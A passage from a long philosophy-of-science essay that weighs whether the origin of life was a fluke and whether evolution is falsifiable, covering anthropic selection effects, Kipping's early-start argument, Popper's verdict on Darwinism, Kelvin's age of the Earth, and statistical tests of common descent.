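The billion-bit figure is just as doubtful. It is the size of the software that people wrote to imitate a modern bacterium, which has billions of years of evolution behind it. The bacterium's genes contain only about a million bits, and the first thing that could copy itself need not have been a cell.

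Endres calls his estimates "crude at best". He concludes that a purely random mixture would lose too much, so something must have pushed the chemistry in a useful direction, perhaps tiny compartments or groups of molecules that helped one another form. In some mathematical models, such groups appear quite suddenly once the mixture is varied enough. He also mentions Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel's suggestion that aliens sent microbes to Earth, which only moves the problem to another planet. He finds a natural origin on Earth viable, "if mind-bending", and deliberately leaves out Koonin's answer that a fluke must happen somewhere in a large enough universe.

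### Why one inhabited planet says so little

The existence of life on Earth does not rule out that its origin was very improbable. Even if only one planet in the universe had life, its inhabitants would find life on their planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can see the universe only from places that produced them. The physicist Brandon Carter applied it to the origin of life in 1983.

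*Beyond Mediocrity* (Balbi and Lingam, 2023) uses the analogy of an urn of red and white balls. If someone draws one ball and it is white, you have some reason to think that white balls are common. Now suppose that you were asleep while someone drew ball after ball, with orders to wake you only for a white one. You would wake to a white ball whether white balls were common or extremely rare, so you learn only that the urn held at least one.

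They then calculated how much the existence of life on Earth should change people's minds. An optimist starts by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, so very small ones get hardly any weight. An agnostic gives equal weight to each power of ten, and a pessimist strongly favours tiny values. None of them considers a probability below one in 10¹⁵. The table shows each one's lower limit, with 95% confidence, on the chance of life per habitable planet.

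| | Before considering life on Earth | If the galaxy has 10 habitable planets | If it has 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1 in 20 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 20 |
| Agnostic | 1 in 190 trillion | 1 in 67 | 1 in 18,000 |
| Pessimist | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 1 in 200 trillion | 1 in 280 trillion |

The optimist and the pessimist barely change their views. Only the agnostic learns much, and learns less when there are more habitable planets, because a lower probability per planet is then enough to produce one success. The large number of planets, often cited as a reason that life must be common, also makes it easier to believe that life is a fluke.

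In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) reach a similar result in a different way. They find that our existence is evidence only against probabilities so low that observers would be unlikely to arise anywhere.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) disputes Carter's argument. It proposes judging the evidence from the standpoint of the Earth before life began, when it was just another lifeless planet. On this view, the later appearance of life on Earth does tell us something about such planets. This would be convincing if someone had chosen the Earth at that time and waited to see what happened, but we are considering the Earth because we live on it. The paper agrees that a single example supports only limited conclusions.

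### Does life's early start help?

Life seems to have appeared soon after the Earth became habitable, and it may not have had to appear that early for observers to exist. In *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth* (2002), Charles Lineweaver and Davis compare planets to people who buy a lottery ticket every day. If everyone in a group of gamblers has won at least once within 12 days, you can't learn anything about the odds from the fact that one of them has won. But if you pick a member at random and learn that he won within the first three days, you have some reason to think that winning is fairly easy. Lineweaver and Davis calculate, with 95% confidence, that the daily chance of winning is above 12%.

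Using the same method, they concluded that life has a more than 13% chance of arising on planets older than about a billion years, if those planets have the same unknown chance of producing life as Earth had.

This makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Lineweaver and Davis allow up to 600 million years for life to have started on Earth. If 30% of Earth-like planets get life in their first 600 million years, then among those with life by the Earth's present age, 32% got it that early. If only 3% do, the figure is 14%. Making life even rarer hardly lowers this figure, because when life is extremely improbable, the few planets that get it are about equally likely to get it at any time. About one in eight of them will get it within the first 600 million years of a 4.6-billion-year history, so an early start is only a mild coincidence even if life is a fluke.

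In *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, Brewer (2008) found some evidence that life is common but could not rule out that it began only once in the history of the universe. He attributed Lineweaver and Davis's stronger result to an assumption they had made, apparently unintentionally, about which probabilities were plausible beforehand. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) also concluded that life's early start on Earth is consistent with life being rare.

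In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, the astronomer David Kipping (2025) makes the best case from timing that abiogenesis (the origin of life) happens quickly on Earth-like planets. He relies on a recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, only about 200 million years after the first oceans. He also takes into account that intelligent observers may need a very long time to evolve. If they do, life has to start early on any planet with such observers, which makes its early start on Earth weaker evidence.

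Kipping compares a fast origin of life with a slow one. With the Earth's dates, his formula gives odds in favour of the fast origin of at least

T / 2t

where T is the total time for which the Earth can support life, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time before the first sign of life, about 0.2 billion. The answer is about 13 to 1. Older evidence had given lower odds, nearly 4 to 1 from fossils and nearly 9 to 1 from carbon in an ancient crystal. Statisticians often call anything above 10 to 1 strong evidence.

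To see roughly where the 13 comes from, suppose that life and intelligence are both so improbable that hardly any planet gets them in time. On the few that do, the dates when they appear will be like two random points in the 5.3 billion years, with life at the earlier one. The earlier of two random points falls within the first 0.2 billion years about one time in 13.

The evidence could have led us to conclude that the origin of life was improbable. According to *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), in which Kipping developed the method, we would have reached that conclusion if the oldest signs of life were less than 680 million years old.

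But the odds against a slow origin stay at about 13 to 1 however improbable it is, whether it happens on one planet in a thousand or Koonin's one in 10¹⁰¹⁸. Someone who was 99% sure that life was a fluke should still be about 88% sure after hearing Kipping's argument.

Kipping himself warns that the new date for the common ancestor may be wrong and that conditions like the Earth's may be very rare. Lineweaver and Davis raise a further problem, that life may have had to start early or not at all. The heavy meteorite impacts on the young Earth, for example, might have driven some necessary chemistry. If life could start only in the first few hundred million years, it would have started early even if it was a fluke.

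### Dawkins's limit on luck

Dawkins, as quoted by Sober, limits the luck that a theory of the origin of life may assume to "one in N, where N is the number of suitable planets in the universe". Dawkins put N at no more than 100 billion billion, or 10²⁰. We should therefore reject any theory that gives life on Earth a chance of less than one in 10²⁰.

Sober objects in general to rejecting a theory because it makes a result improbable, and he also finds a mistake in how Dawkins set the limit. If at least one planet in N has life, then one in N may be a fair estimate of the lowest average probability of life arising on suitable planets. But some planets will have a better chance than average and others a worse one, so a theory could correctly give the Earth a below-average chance. Sober calls assuming otherwise the "Lake Woebegone Fallacy", after the fictional town where all the children are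 above average.

Dawkins's limit is a better rough guide than this suggests. If each of N planets has one chance in N of producing life, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If each has a thousandth of that chance, life will probably appear nowhere, so its existence anywhere would be surprising. Balbi and Lingam's agnostic reaches nearly the same limit: with 10,000 habitable planets, the lowest believable probability is one in 18,000. But the agnostic reaches it by weighing low probabilities against higher ones, and the pessimist in the table, who saw the same evidence, still accepts probabilities far below the limit.

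The limit also depends on how many planets exist, including those we can't see. If N counts only planets in the observable universe, Koonin's fluke exceeds the limit by a factor of about 10^1000. If space is infinite, so is N, and there is no longer any limit on luck.

### Is improbability a reason to keep looking?

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2007 that researchers are mistaken if they reject chance because it makes life so improbable, yet refuse to consider design. Knab sets out White's argument and replies to it in *Origins of Life Research Does Not Rest on a Mistake* (2016).

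White imagines finding pebbles on a beach. If they lie in order of size, we suspect that waves or some other physical process sorted them. If they form a smiling stick figure, we suspect that a person arranged them. If they are scattered haphazardly, we don't suspect anything other than chance, because no other explanation would make that exact arrangement more probable.

White then asks what would make life more probable. An agent might want living things to exist, but he sees "no conceivable reason" why blind physical forces should be biased "toward the marvelous". He concludes that unless we suspect a purpose, we should be content to call life an extremely improbable "happy accident". Critics of evolution complain that naturalists insist on finding a mechanism, but White thinks the improbability alone gives naturalists no reason to expect one.

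Knab answers that we can have evidence of a physical bias before we can explain it. Suppose we filled 1,000 paper bags with the molecules that were common on the early Earth, shook them, and found that 90% of the bags contained things that copy themselves. We would be sure that chemistry made such things likely, even if nobody could explain why.

He makes the point precise with a coin that geological forces have formed in a crack in the Earth. We have no idea whether it favours heads or tails, so we treat every possible bias as equally plausible. It then has a one in three chance of landing heads twice, compared with one in four for a fair coin. Two heads are therefore some evidence that a coin is the geological one, although we had no reason to expect it to favour heads.

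This shows that White's inference is invalid, but the example is less useful for understanding the origin of life than Knab hopes. We can learn nothing from a single toss, because both coins have an even chance of landing heads. Life on Earth seems more like a single toss whose result we could see only if it was heads. Knab replies that living molecules contain repetition that chance would not produce, such as the alternating sugars and phosphates along DNA. This repetition may show that those units join easily, but estimates like Koonin's concern the order of the nucleotides, which is not repetitive in this way, and modern DNA is in any case a product of evolution.

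Another of Knab's arguments uses a die with a quintillion (10¹⁸) sides. The die is either fair or loaded so that it always lands on one particular number. Knab gives fairness the same prior probability as each of the quintillion kinds of loading. If the die lands on 42, it is almost certainly loaded to do so. But we were already almost certain before the roll that it was loaded, because we gave fairness only about one chance in a quintillion. If we had started with a 50% chance that the die was fair and divided the other 50% equally among the kinds of loading, the chance that it was fair would still be 50% after the roll.

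So the roll is no evidence about whether the die is loaded, and our conclusion depends entirely on what we believed beforehand. Knab accepts this, but he argues that we know so little about conditions on the early Earth that nobody should have been confident that life's ingredients combined at random. That makes it reasonable to search for a mechanism.

White is right that a tiny probability is not, by itself, evidence of a hidden mechanism. But researchers don't need such evidence to start looking for one. They have good reason to doubt the tiny probabilities, which assume that chemistry works like a random draw, and they can only test that assumption by studying chemistry.

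### Does an infinite universe explain everything?

If everything that physics allows happens somewhere, someone could "explain" any event by saying it had to happen somewhere. Krakauer pointed out that an infinite multiverse makes an eye as certain as an atom, and that Koonin might as well have claimed the whole history of life appeared in one step. This kind of explanation has the same fault as "God did it", because both fit every possible event.

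But we can still ask what most observers in our position would find. In an infinite universe, someone tosses a fair coin and gets Dembski's thousand heads in a row. If you got a thousand heads, you should still suspect a trick, because far more of the people who see that result are using trick coins.

Koonin reasons in a similar way about life. He accepts that chance must somewhere produce complicated organisms all at once, but says that organisms that evolved will vastly outnumber them. He therefore thinks we should assume that evolution took over from chance at the simplest stage where it could. This makes his proposal reasonable only if nothing much simpler than his 1,800 nucleotides could have started evolution, which researchers are trying to find out.

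Observation selection effects also account only for improbable events that observers need in order to exist. The origin of life is such an event, but the evolution of bat sonar is not, because humans could exist without bats. If somebody showed that bat sonar was too improbable to have evolved anywhere in the observable universe, a biologist could not explain it by saying that without it we would not be here to notice.

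In an infinite universe, both the evolved organisms and the accidental ones are infinite in number, so saying that one kind is more common requires a rule for counting them. Krakauer complained that Koonin had not supplied one. Koonin replied that in an infinite universe probability is simply frequency, but that leaves open how to measure the frequency.

Critics can fairly say that anyone who accepts an infinite universe can keep believing in a natural origin of life however improbable it looks, as long as the probability is not zero. But the cosmology is what allows this, and such a person could keep the belief even if scientists dropped methodological naturalism. Scientists would then have to compare the fluke with a design hypothesis, which would require knowing how probable life would be if there were a designer.

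### How to tell a fluke from ordinary chemistry

The best test would be to look for a second, independent origin of life. Our existence guarantees that we find life on Earth, but we could easily find Mars or Jupiter's moon Europa lifeless, so the result there would not be guaranteed by a selection effect. Suppose one theory gives life a one in ten chance of starting on a suitable world, and another gives it a one in 10²⁰ chance. Finding an independent origin on the next suitable world we examine would favour the first theory by 10¹⁹ to 1, compared with the 13 to 1 that Kipping gets from the timing of life's origin on Earth.

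The second origin would have to be independent. Meteorites can travel between Mars and Earth, perhaps carrying microbes. Koonin predicted that any life we find on Mars or Europa will be related to life on Earth. Martian microbes with our genetic code would fit that prediction, while microbes with a completely different chemistry would be very hard to reconcile with his view that the origin of life was a fluke.

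Finding no life would be weaker evidence. If one suitable planet in ten had life, the chance of finding none on 30 of them would be about 4%, so a thorough search that found none could make the one-in-ten figure hard to believe. But it could not distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in 10¹⁰¹⁸, since we would expect all 30 planets to be empty in either case.

Chemists can test whether the origin of life was a fluke by trying to make a replicator from simple ingredients. Success would show that a natural route exists, but how probable that route is would depend on how much the chemists had to intervene. If they had to purify the ingredients at each stage and add them in the right order, the same steps might almost never have happened on the early Earth. If a replicator formed repeatedly in a rough mixture under a wide range of conditions, a fluke would no longer be a plausible explanation.

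### Assuming a natural origin and having evidence for one

A chemist looking for a natural origin of life has to assume, while working, that there is one to find. This is no more suspicious than a detective assuming that a missing person left some trace. The assumption commits the chemist to a method of searching, but it would be circular to count it as evidence that the search will succeed.

There is some evidence that life had a natural origin. Experiments with sparks in simple gases have produced amino acids, and Endres notes that the Murchison meteorite contains more than 60 kinds, along with some of the components of RNA. Ribozymes show that RNA can do some of the work that proteins do in modern cells. Together with the long success of natural explanations elsewhere, these findings make a natural origin reasonable to expect. But they concern only the ingredients and some separate steps,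 and nobody has shown how the ingredients became something that copied itself and could evolve.

The charge is therefore partly right about the origin of life. Many scientists are more confident that it was natural than the direct evidence justifies, and would probably remain so even if every current theory failed. But they do not treat any of those theories as true by default. Koonin rejected the most popular one in print, and the same journal published the objections of reviewers who disagreed with him. A teacher can honestly tell students that researchers expect to find a natural explanation but have not yet found one. Critics are right to object if the teacher says that chemists have already shown how life began.

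## What evidence would count against evolution?

The second premise of the charge is that evolution is the only natural explanation of life's history, and the conclusion is that no result could overturn it. Whether these claims are true depends on what evolution rules out and whether any other natural theory has competed with it. Critics who call evolution unfalsifiable often cite the philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability famous and once doubted that Darwin's theory was falsifiable.

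### Popper's verdict and his retraction

Popper held that a theory is scientific only if experience could refute it. Lutz finds his reasons unconvincing, partly because Popper assumed that scientific theories are always universal statements. "There is a lowest temperature" is a scientific claim, but no list of temperature readings could refute it.

In his 1974 autobiography, Popper called Darwinism a "metaphysical research programme" rather than a testable theory. *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?* (Dolbeault, 2024) sets out Popper's reasons. He thought that if life on Mars turned out to consist of exactly three species of bacteria, this would not refute Darwinism, because we would say that only these three were well enough adapted to survive. We could say the same about one species or none. He thought the theory's only real prediction was that change would be gradual. He also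 called the theory almost tautological, because biologists explain survival by adaptation but find it hard to measure adaptation except by survival.

Popper preferred Darwinism to theistic explanations of adaptation, which he thought invoked a special cause just to explain it. He used "metaphysical research programme" to mean a general idea that guides research and may later become testable, as the ancient idea of atoms did. His verdict applied to natural selection. He accepted that living species had evolved, and in a 1980 letter to New Scientist he wrote that the study of evolutionary history is a science.

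Popper partly retracted his 1974 verdict in 1978, so quoting the earlier verdict alone misleads readers. Matt (2010), in *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution*, reproduces the passage in which Popper wrote, "I have changed my mind about the testability and logical status" of natural selection, and called this a recantation. Dolbeault argues that Popper changed his mind very little. Popper now said that a narrow theory of natural selection, which leaves out competition for mates, is testable but false, since it cannot explain features such as the peacock's tail. The broader theory that biologists hold includes sexual selection, and Dolbeault thinks Popper still considered it hard to test.

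Michael Ruse answered the Mars example in 1977 by arguing that a complete lack of new species would falsify part of the theory if the planet had varied and isolated habitats, genetic variation and a long history of life. Dolbeault replies that Ruse put no numbers on these conditions, so a defender could always say that the habitats were not varied enough. He adds that several non-Darwinian theories of evolution would also lead us to expect many species.

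Dolbeault is right that natural selection, stated in general terms, predicts very little. But the same is true of Newton's second law, which says that force equals mass times acceleration. Nobody can use it to predict a planet's path without knowing which forces act on the planet.

### Duhem, Kelvin and the age of the Earth

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that scientists cannot test a theory by itself. To get a prediction, they must add auxiliary assumptions about instruments, starting conditions and other theories. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, for example, the false assumption was that astronomers knew all the planets.

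Evolution faced a serious conflict of this kind in the 1860s. William Thomson, the physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, calculated how long the Earth had been cooling since it was molten. The temperature rises as you go down a mine, and in a cooling solid this rise becomes gentler with age. His formula was

t = T² / (π × κ × g²)

where t is the age, T is the difference between the starting temperature and the surface temperature, κ measures how fast heat spreads through rock, and g is the rise in temperature with depth. Kelvin used 7,000°F for T, 400 square feet a year for κ, and 1°F for every 50 feet for g. The answer is about 98 million years. Allowing for uncertainty, he gave a range of 20 to 400 million, and by 1897 he preferred 20 to 40 million.

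Darwin thought natural selection needed much more time than Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age allowed. In the first edition of the *Origin*, he guessed that the erosion of one valley in southern England had taken about 300 million years, though he later removed the guess. He told Alfred Russel Wallace that Kelvin's views were "one of my sorest troubles".

The conflict depended on at least three things besides evolution: how fast natural selection works, whether the Earth has a source of heat, and how heat moves inside it. Darwin suggested in later editions that conditions, and therefore species, had changed faster on the young Earth. In 1895 the engineer John Perry, once Kelvin's assistant, questioned Kelvin's assumption about how heat moves. If heat moves more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface, the interior keeps supplying heat to the crust, and the temperature can still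 rise steeply with depth after billions of years.

Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge such adjustments. He thought that scientists work within research programmes, each with a core of ideas they protect and a belt of auxiliary assumptions they are willing to change. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only accommodate contrary evidence.

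Darwin's adjustment looks degenerating, because nobody at the time could check how fast species had changed on the young Earth. Perry's suggestion was better, because people could investigate the physics without relying on evolution. The decisive evidence came from radioactivity. In 1907 the chemist Bertram Boltwood used the decay of uranium into lead to estimate that rocks were from about 400 million to more than 2 billion years old. Later measurements put the Earth's age at about 4.5 billion years. Radioactive dating could have shown that the Earth was 30 million years old, which would have counted heavily against evolution.

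Until Perry, however, Darwin's defenders had no good answer to Kelvin, so it was reasonable to lose some confidence in natural selection. Many biologists did, partly for this reason. Few of them gave up descent, but they took more interest in natural causes that might work faster. Kelvin's result therefore helped natural alternatives to selection without helping creation.

Lakatos's account also gives critics some support. TalkOrigins Archive's *Evolution and Philosophy* quotes the philosopher David Hull, who asked scientists whether they should be willing to re-examine any view they held. All of them said yes, but when he asked whether evolutionary theory could be false, most promptly said no. The article suggests that they thought he was asking whether biologists were likely to drop the theory, and that most physicists would give the same answer about atoms. That is probably true, but it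 also means that we cannot rely on biologists' statements of open-mindedness and have to look at what evidence could count against the theory.

### What could refute common descent?

If living things share ancestors, their inherited features should mostly form groups within groups, because each lineage passes its changes on to the lineages that descend from it.

Reasons to Believe quotes two biologists on what would contradict evolution. Morris Goodman, a founder of molecular anthropology, wrote that "chaotic patterns" would do so, meaning that different proteins and DNA sequences gave no consistent set of relationships. Jerry Coyne's hypothetical example was a blue whale genome that would be, on the whole, closer to those of fish than to those of mammals. He allowed for some conflict between single genes, because genes occasionally move between species.

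Similarity alone is weak evidence of common descent. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast. According to Brigandt, Sober argues that whether a similarity favours common ancestry depends on how the feature evolved, and that in some conditions a similarity would favour separate ancestry. Similarities that serve no function are usually better evidence. Humans and other apes all carry a broken copy of a gene that most mammals use to make vitamin C, and the copies share some of the same damage. If humans and other apes had separate origins, there would be no obvious reason for their copies to be damaged in the same places.

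Chromosomes provided another test. Humans have 23 pairs, while chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have 24. Losing a whole pair would almost certainly be fatal, so if we share an ancestor with these apes, two of its chromosomes probably joined to make one of ours. In 1991 geneticists reported that the middle of human chromosome 2 contains two end-to-end stretches of the repeated DNA normally found at the tips of chromosomes. If every human chromosome had matched a single ape chromosome, with one ape pair missing, common descent would have been much harder to believe.

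### Fossils in the wrong order

Biologists also make claims about which branches of the tree of life came first. J. B. S. Haldane reportedly said that fossil rabbits in the Precambrian would change his mind about evolution. Precambrian rocks are more than 538 million years old, so such a rabbit would be over 300 million years older than the oldest known mammals, which lived about 225 million years ago.

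A single fossil rabbit in Precambrian rock would probably not be enough to overturn the accepted history of animals. Geologists would first suspect a hoax, a mislabelled rock or a rabbit that had died in its burrow. That suspicion would be reasonable, just as physicists were right to suspect an error when neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. But several rabbits from different sites, all in undisturbed rock, would overturn that history. Somebody could still defend common descent by proposing a much older line of mammals, but they would have to explain why those mammals and their ancestors had left no other trace.

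Neil Shubin and his colleagues wanted to find an animal intermediate between fish and four-limbed land animals. They knew of likely fish precursors from about 385 million years ago and four-limbed animals from about 365 million years ago, so they searched rocks about 375 million years old in Arctic Canada. In 2004 they found *Tiktaalik*, which had scales and fins but also a neck and wrist-like bones.

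In 2010, however, other palaeontologists reported footprints from Poland, about 390 million years old, that they attributed to four-limbed animals. Some researchers think fish made the marks. If the original interpretation is correct, *Tiktaalik* was a late survivor of an older group, and Shubin's team was somewhat lucky to find it where they did. The prediction is therefore less impressive than it first looked. But an error of 15 or 20 million years in a patchy fossil record is far easier to believe than one of 300 million.

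Darwin had a similar difficulty with the sudden appearance of animals in Cambrian rocks. He wrote that it would be fatal to his theory if many species of the same family had really started "all at once", and he blamed the gaps on an imperfect fossil record. People could check this explanation, because it led him to expect that life had been abundant for vast periods before the Cambrian. Since the 1950s, palaeontologists have found fossils of microbes that lived billions of years earlier. The evidence from animals fits his expectation less well, since their clear fossils begin only a few tens of millions of years before the Cambrian.

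### Natural selection and the tests Darwin proposed

Evolutionary theory also claims that natural selection produces adaptations. Darwin wrote that his theory would break down if anybody found a complex organ "which could not possibly have been formed by numerous, successive, slight modifications". Dolbeault doubts that this is a real test, because Darwin gave no figures for complexity or time. Showing that something could not possibly have happened is also very hard, as Behe's attempts illustrate. We can use figures to test a particular proposed route, such as one that requires several useless mutations in a small population, but a failed test would refute only that route.

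Darwin proposed a better test when he wrote that a structure formed in any species "for the exclusive good of another species" would "annihilate" his theory. Natural selection favours features only if they help their owners or their owners' relatives. A modern dairy cow gives far more milk than her calf needs, which benefits the farmer but does little for her. We can explain this because we know farmers bred her. If wild animals had many features like this, we would have good reason to suspect that someone had bred them.

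Popper's complaint about adaptation and survival also has an answer, at least in some cases. Peter and Rosemary Grant measured the beaks of finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, and found that deeper beaks crack harder seeds. In 1977 a drought left mainly large, hard seeds, and most of the finches died. The survivors had deeper beaks on average, and so did their offspring. Biologists can predict the size of such a change with the formula

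R = h² × S

where S is the difference between the average parent and the average of the whole population before selection, h² is the share of that difference that parents pass on, and R is the change in the next generation. If the parents' beaks were half a millimetre deeper than average and h² was 0.8, the next generation's beaks should be 0.4 mm deeper. The Grants could have found that deep-beaked birds did no better, or that their offspring had ordinary beaks. In a drought in 2004 and 2005, when a larger species of finch was eating the big seeds, birds with smaller beaks did better.

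This tests selection on one island and doesn't show that selection produced every adaptation. Brigandt mentions an old complaint that when one adaptive explanation fails, some biologists invent another without considering that the feature may not be an adaptation. Popper's criticism fairly applies to anyone who does this. Biologists can avoid the problem by using other species to test whether selection or drift fits better. For instance, if bears in colder places consistently have longer fur, selection is a better explanation than drift, because the direction of drift doesn't depend on climate.

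### Natural rivals that lost

Biologists have considered several other natural theories and rejected them on the evidence, so it is hard to attribute evolution's success to a lack of natural alternatives.

The theory that organisms pass on changes they acquire during life is associated with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Dolbeault notes that it predicts gradual adaptation just as natural selection does, so Popper was right that gradual change cannot decide between them. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück ran an experiment that could. They grew separate cultures of bacteria, exposed each to a virus, and counted the survivors. If contact with the virus gave every bacterium the same small chance of becoming resistant, the counts should have been similar. If resistance came from earlier mutations, most cultures should have had few survivors and a few should have had many, because an early mutant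 had time to leave many descendants.

In one set of 20 cultures, the average was about 11 survivors. If the Lamarckian hypothesis were true, only about one culture in 85,000 would be expected to have no survivors at that average. Yet 11 of the 20 had none, while one had 107 and another had 64. This improbable result counted against a natural theory because a rival natural theory made it much more likely.

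Popper thought that Darwinism's success in explaining how bacteria adapt to penicillin did not exclude non-Darwinian explanations. Luria and Delbrück had already excluded the most obvious alternative, Lamarck's inheritance of acquired traits, for the bacteria they studied. Lamarck's idea has since returned in a limited form. Some bacteria can copy pieces of an attacking virus into their own DNA and pass the resulting immunity to their descendants, and biologists accepted this once they had the evidence.

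A second rival was directed evolution, or orthogenesis, the theory that an inner tendency pushes species along a fixed path. The palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn defended a version of it. Horses seemed to fit the theory because palaeontologists could arrange their fossils in a line, from small animals with several toes to large ones with one. But later fossils showed that the horse family had branched, with several kinds living at the same time and some lineages becoming smaller.

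Some naturalists have proposed that different kinds of life had separate natural origins. Lamarck thought that simple life keeps arising from non-living matter and that each lineage independently becomes more complex. In 1994 Periannan Senapathy argued that many kinds of animal had arisen independently from random DNA in ancient pools. These theories involve nothing supernatural, so methodological naturalism cannot explain why biologists reject them. A much better reason is that some species share the same damage in the same useless gene, which we would not expect if they had separate origins.

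In 1968 Motoo Kimura proposed that most changes in DNA and protein sequences spread by chance rather than by selection, because they make little or no difference to survival. Biologists argued about this natural alternative for decades, and many now accept it for a large share of DNA. They widened "evolution" to include this random drift, as a critic may point out, but they also had to give up a claim about selection that many of them had believed.

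The second premise is therefore roughly true today of common descent among animals and plants, which has no serious natural rival. It is less true of the earliest single-celled life. Brigandt mentions Ford Doolittle and Eric Bapteste's proposal that the main groups of organisms came from a web of cells that exchanged genes and cannot be traced to a single ancestor. Elsewhere, common descent lacks rivals because it prevailed over other natural theories, and a new one could still challenge it.

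### Formal tests of common ancestry

The biologist Rodrigo explains that evolution predicts independent genetic sequences from related species will reflect the same history. In 1982, the New Zealand researchers David Penny, Leslie Foulds and Michael Hendy published a direct test of common descent. They took five proteins from the same 11 species, worked out the best family tree for each protein separately, and compared the trees.

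If we ignore where the tree begins, 11 species can be joined in 34,459,425 different trees. Three species can be joined in only one way. This tree has three branches, and a fourth species could attach to any of them. The result has five branches for a fifth species to attach to, and so on, which for 11 species gives 3 × 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 13 × 15 × 17 possible trees. The researchers could not check every tree by computer, so they developed a method that discards whole batches of trees once it is clear that none can beat the best one found so far.

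Each of these trees divides the species into groups in eight informative ways. Two trees chosen at random would share an average of only about 0.22 divisions, so they would usually have none in common. The trees from the five proteins were not identical, but they were far more alike than random trees. If they had been no more alike than random trees, the result would have counted against common descent.

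In 2010 the biochemist Douglas Theobald tried to test whether all life has one ancestor. He took 23 proteins from 12 species, four each from bacteria, archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) and eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants). He compared how well the sequences fitted a single family tree with how well they fitted several separate ones, penalizing more complicated hypotheses. By his calculation, common ancestry was at least 10²⁸⁶⁰ times as probable as the best alternative.

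Eugene Koonin and Yuri Wolf called Theobald's result "a trivial consequence of significant sequence similarity". They made artificial sequences by choosing the amino acid at each position at random, using the frequencies found in real proteins. These sequences had no family tree, yet Theobald's test favoured common ancestry for them too. Theobald replied that a model based on their method fits the real proteins very badly, because it produces similarity without the pattern of groups within groups. In 2014 Leonardo de Oliveira Martins and David Posada found that lining up sequences before comparing them, as researchers do, can push the test towards common ancestry, because it makes even unrelated sequences look more alike.

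Koonin and Wolf did not doubt that life has a common ancestry, and neither criticism is evidence for separate origins. But the enormous figure, like Dembski's calculation with the two coins, depends on having considered the right alternatives, so we shouldn't take it literally.

In 2016, David Baum and colleagues tested whether primates share an ancestor against the alternatives that every species began separately or that every family did. The second alternative is closer to what many modern creationists believe, since they often allow change within a created "kind". Using anatomy, DNA and geographical distribution, Baum's team rejected both alternatives with extremely small p-values.

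A small p-value counts against the particular version of separate ancestry that the researchers tested, in which nothing would make separately created species fit a tree. Somebody could reply that a creator chose to arrange primates as if they were related, but the same reply would fit almost any other arrangement. Common descent is easier to refute because it is compatible with only some arrangements of features among species.

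### Do biologists explain conflicting trees away?

Fazale Rana thinks common descent has already failed its test, because trees built from different genes often disagree. Biologists commonly attribute this to incomplete lineage sorting, but Rana objects that they infer the sorting from the disagreement it is supposed to explain.

Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas illustrate the explanation. Most biologists think that the ancestors of gorillas branched off first, and that humans and chimpanzees separated later. If we trace a human copy and a chimpanzee copy of one short stretch of DNA back in time, their lines of descent must eventually meet in a single ancestral copy. They don't necessarily meet as soon as they reach the shared ancestors of humans and chimpanzees, because that population contained many copies of every gene.

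If there were N breeding individuals, each with two copies of a gene, the chance that two copies came from the same copy one generation earlier was 1/(2N). The chance that they stayed separate for T generations was close to e^(−T/(2N)), where T is the number of generations between the branching of the gorillas and the separation of humans from chimpanzees.

If the human and chimpanzee copies met during that time, the gene's tree matches the tree of the species. If they did not, both entered the older population that also included the gorillas' ancestors. There were then three copies, and any two of them were equally likely to meet first. One third of the time it was still the human and chimpanzee copies. The expected proportions of the three gene trees are therefore:

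- human and chimpanzee closest: 1 − (2/3)e⁻ᵗ
- human and gorilla closest: (1/3)e⁻ᵗ
- chimpanzee and gorilla closest: (1/3)e⁻ᵗ

| t | Human and chimpanzee closest | Human and gorilla closest | Chimpanzee and gorilla closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 75% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 91% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Biologists should expect different genes to give different trees when two separations happened close together in a large population. The tree that matches the order in which the species separated should be the most common, and the other two should be about equally common. When geneticists published the gorilla genome in 2012, they reported that humans and gorillas were closest in about 15% of the genome, and chimpanzees and gorillas in about another 15%. If the figures had been 29% and 1%, incomplete lineage sorting could not have explained them by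 itself.

More complete genomes have raised the total. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) inferred incomplete lineage sorting in an average of 39.5% of the non-sex chromosomes, partly because they could include more repetitive DNA. They dated the gorilla split to 10.6–10.9 million years ago and the human–chimpanzee split to 5.5–6.3 million years ago, and estimated an effective population size of 198,000 between the two splits. With the midpoints of these date ranges and an assumed 25 years per generation, T is about 194,000 and t is about 0.49. The formula then predicts that 41% of gene trees will disagree with the species tree, close to the 39.5% inferred from the genomes.

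This agreement is a weak test because the researchers estimated the population size partly from the amount of disagreement, so the two were bound to fit reasonably well. Rana could fairly object if someone presented it as a real test.

The X chromosome is a better test. Females have two copies and males have one, so a population has only three copies of the X for every four of another chromosome. Lineages on the X should therefore sort faster. Starting from 39.5% for the other chromosomes, the formula predicts about 33% for the X. Yoo and colleagues found 24%, so the formula correctly predicted a lower figure but underestimated the drop. To get 24%, the population of X chromosomes would have to be about half the size of another chromosome's, not three quarters.

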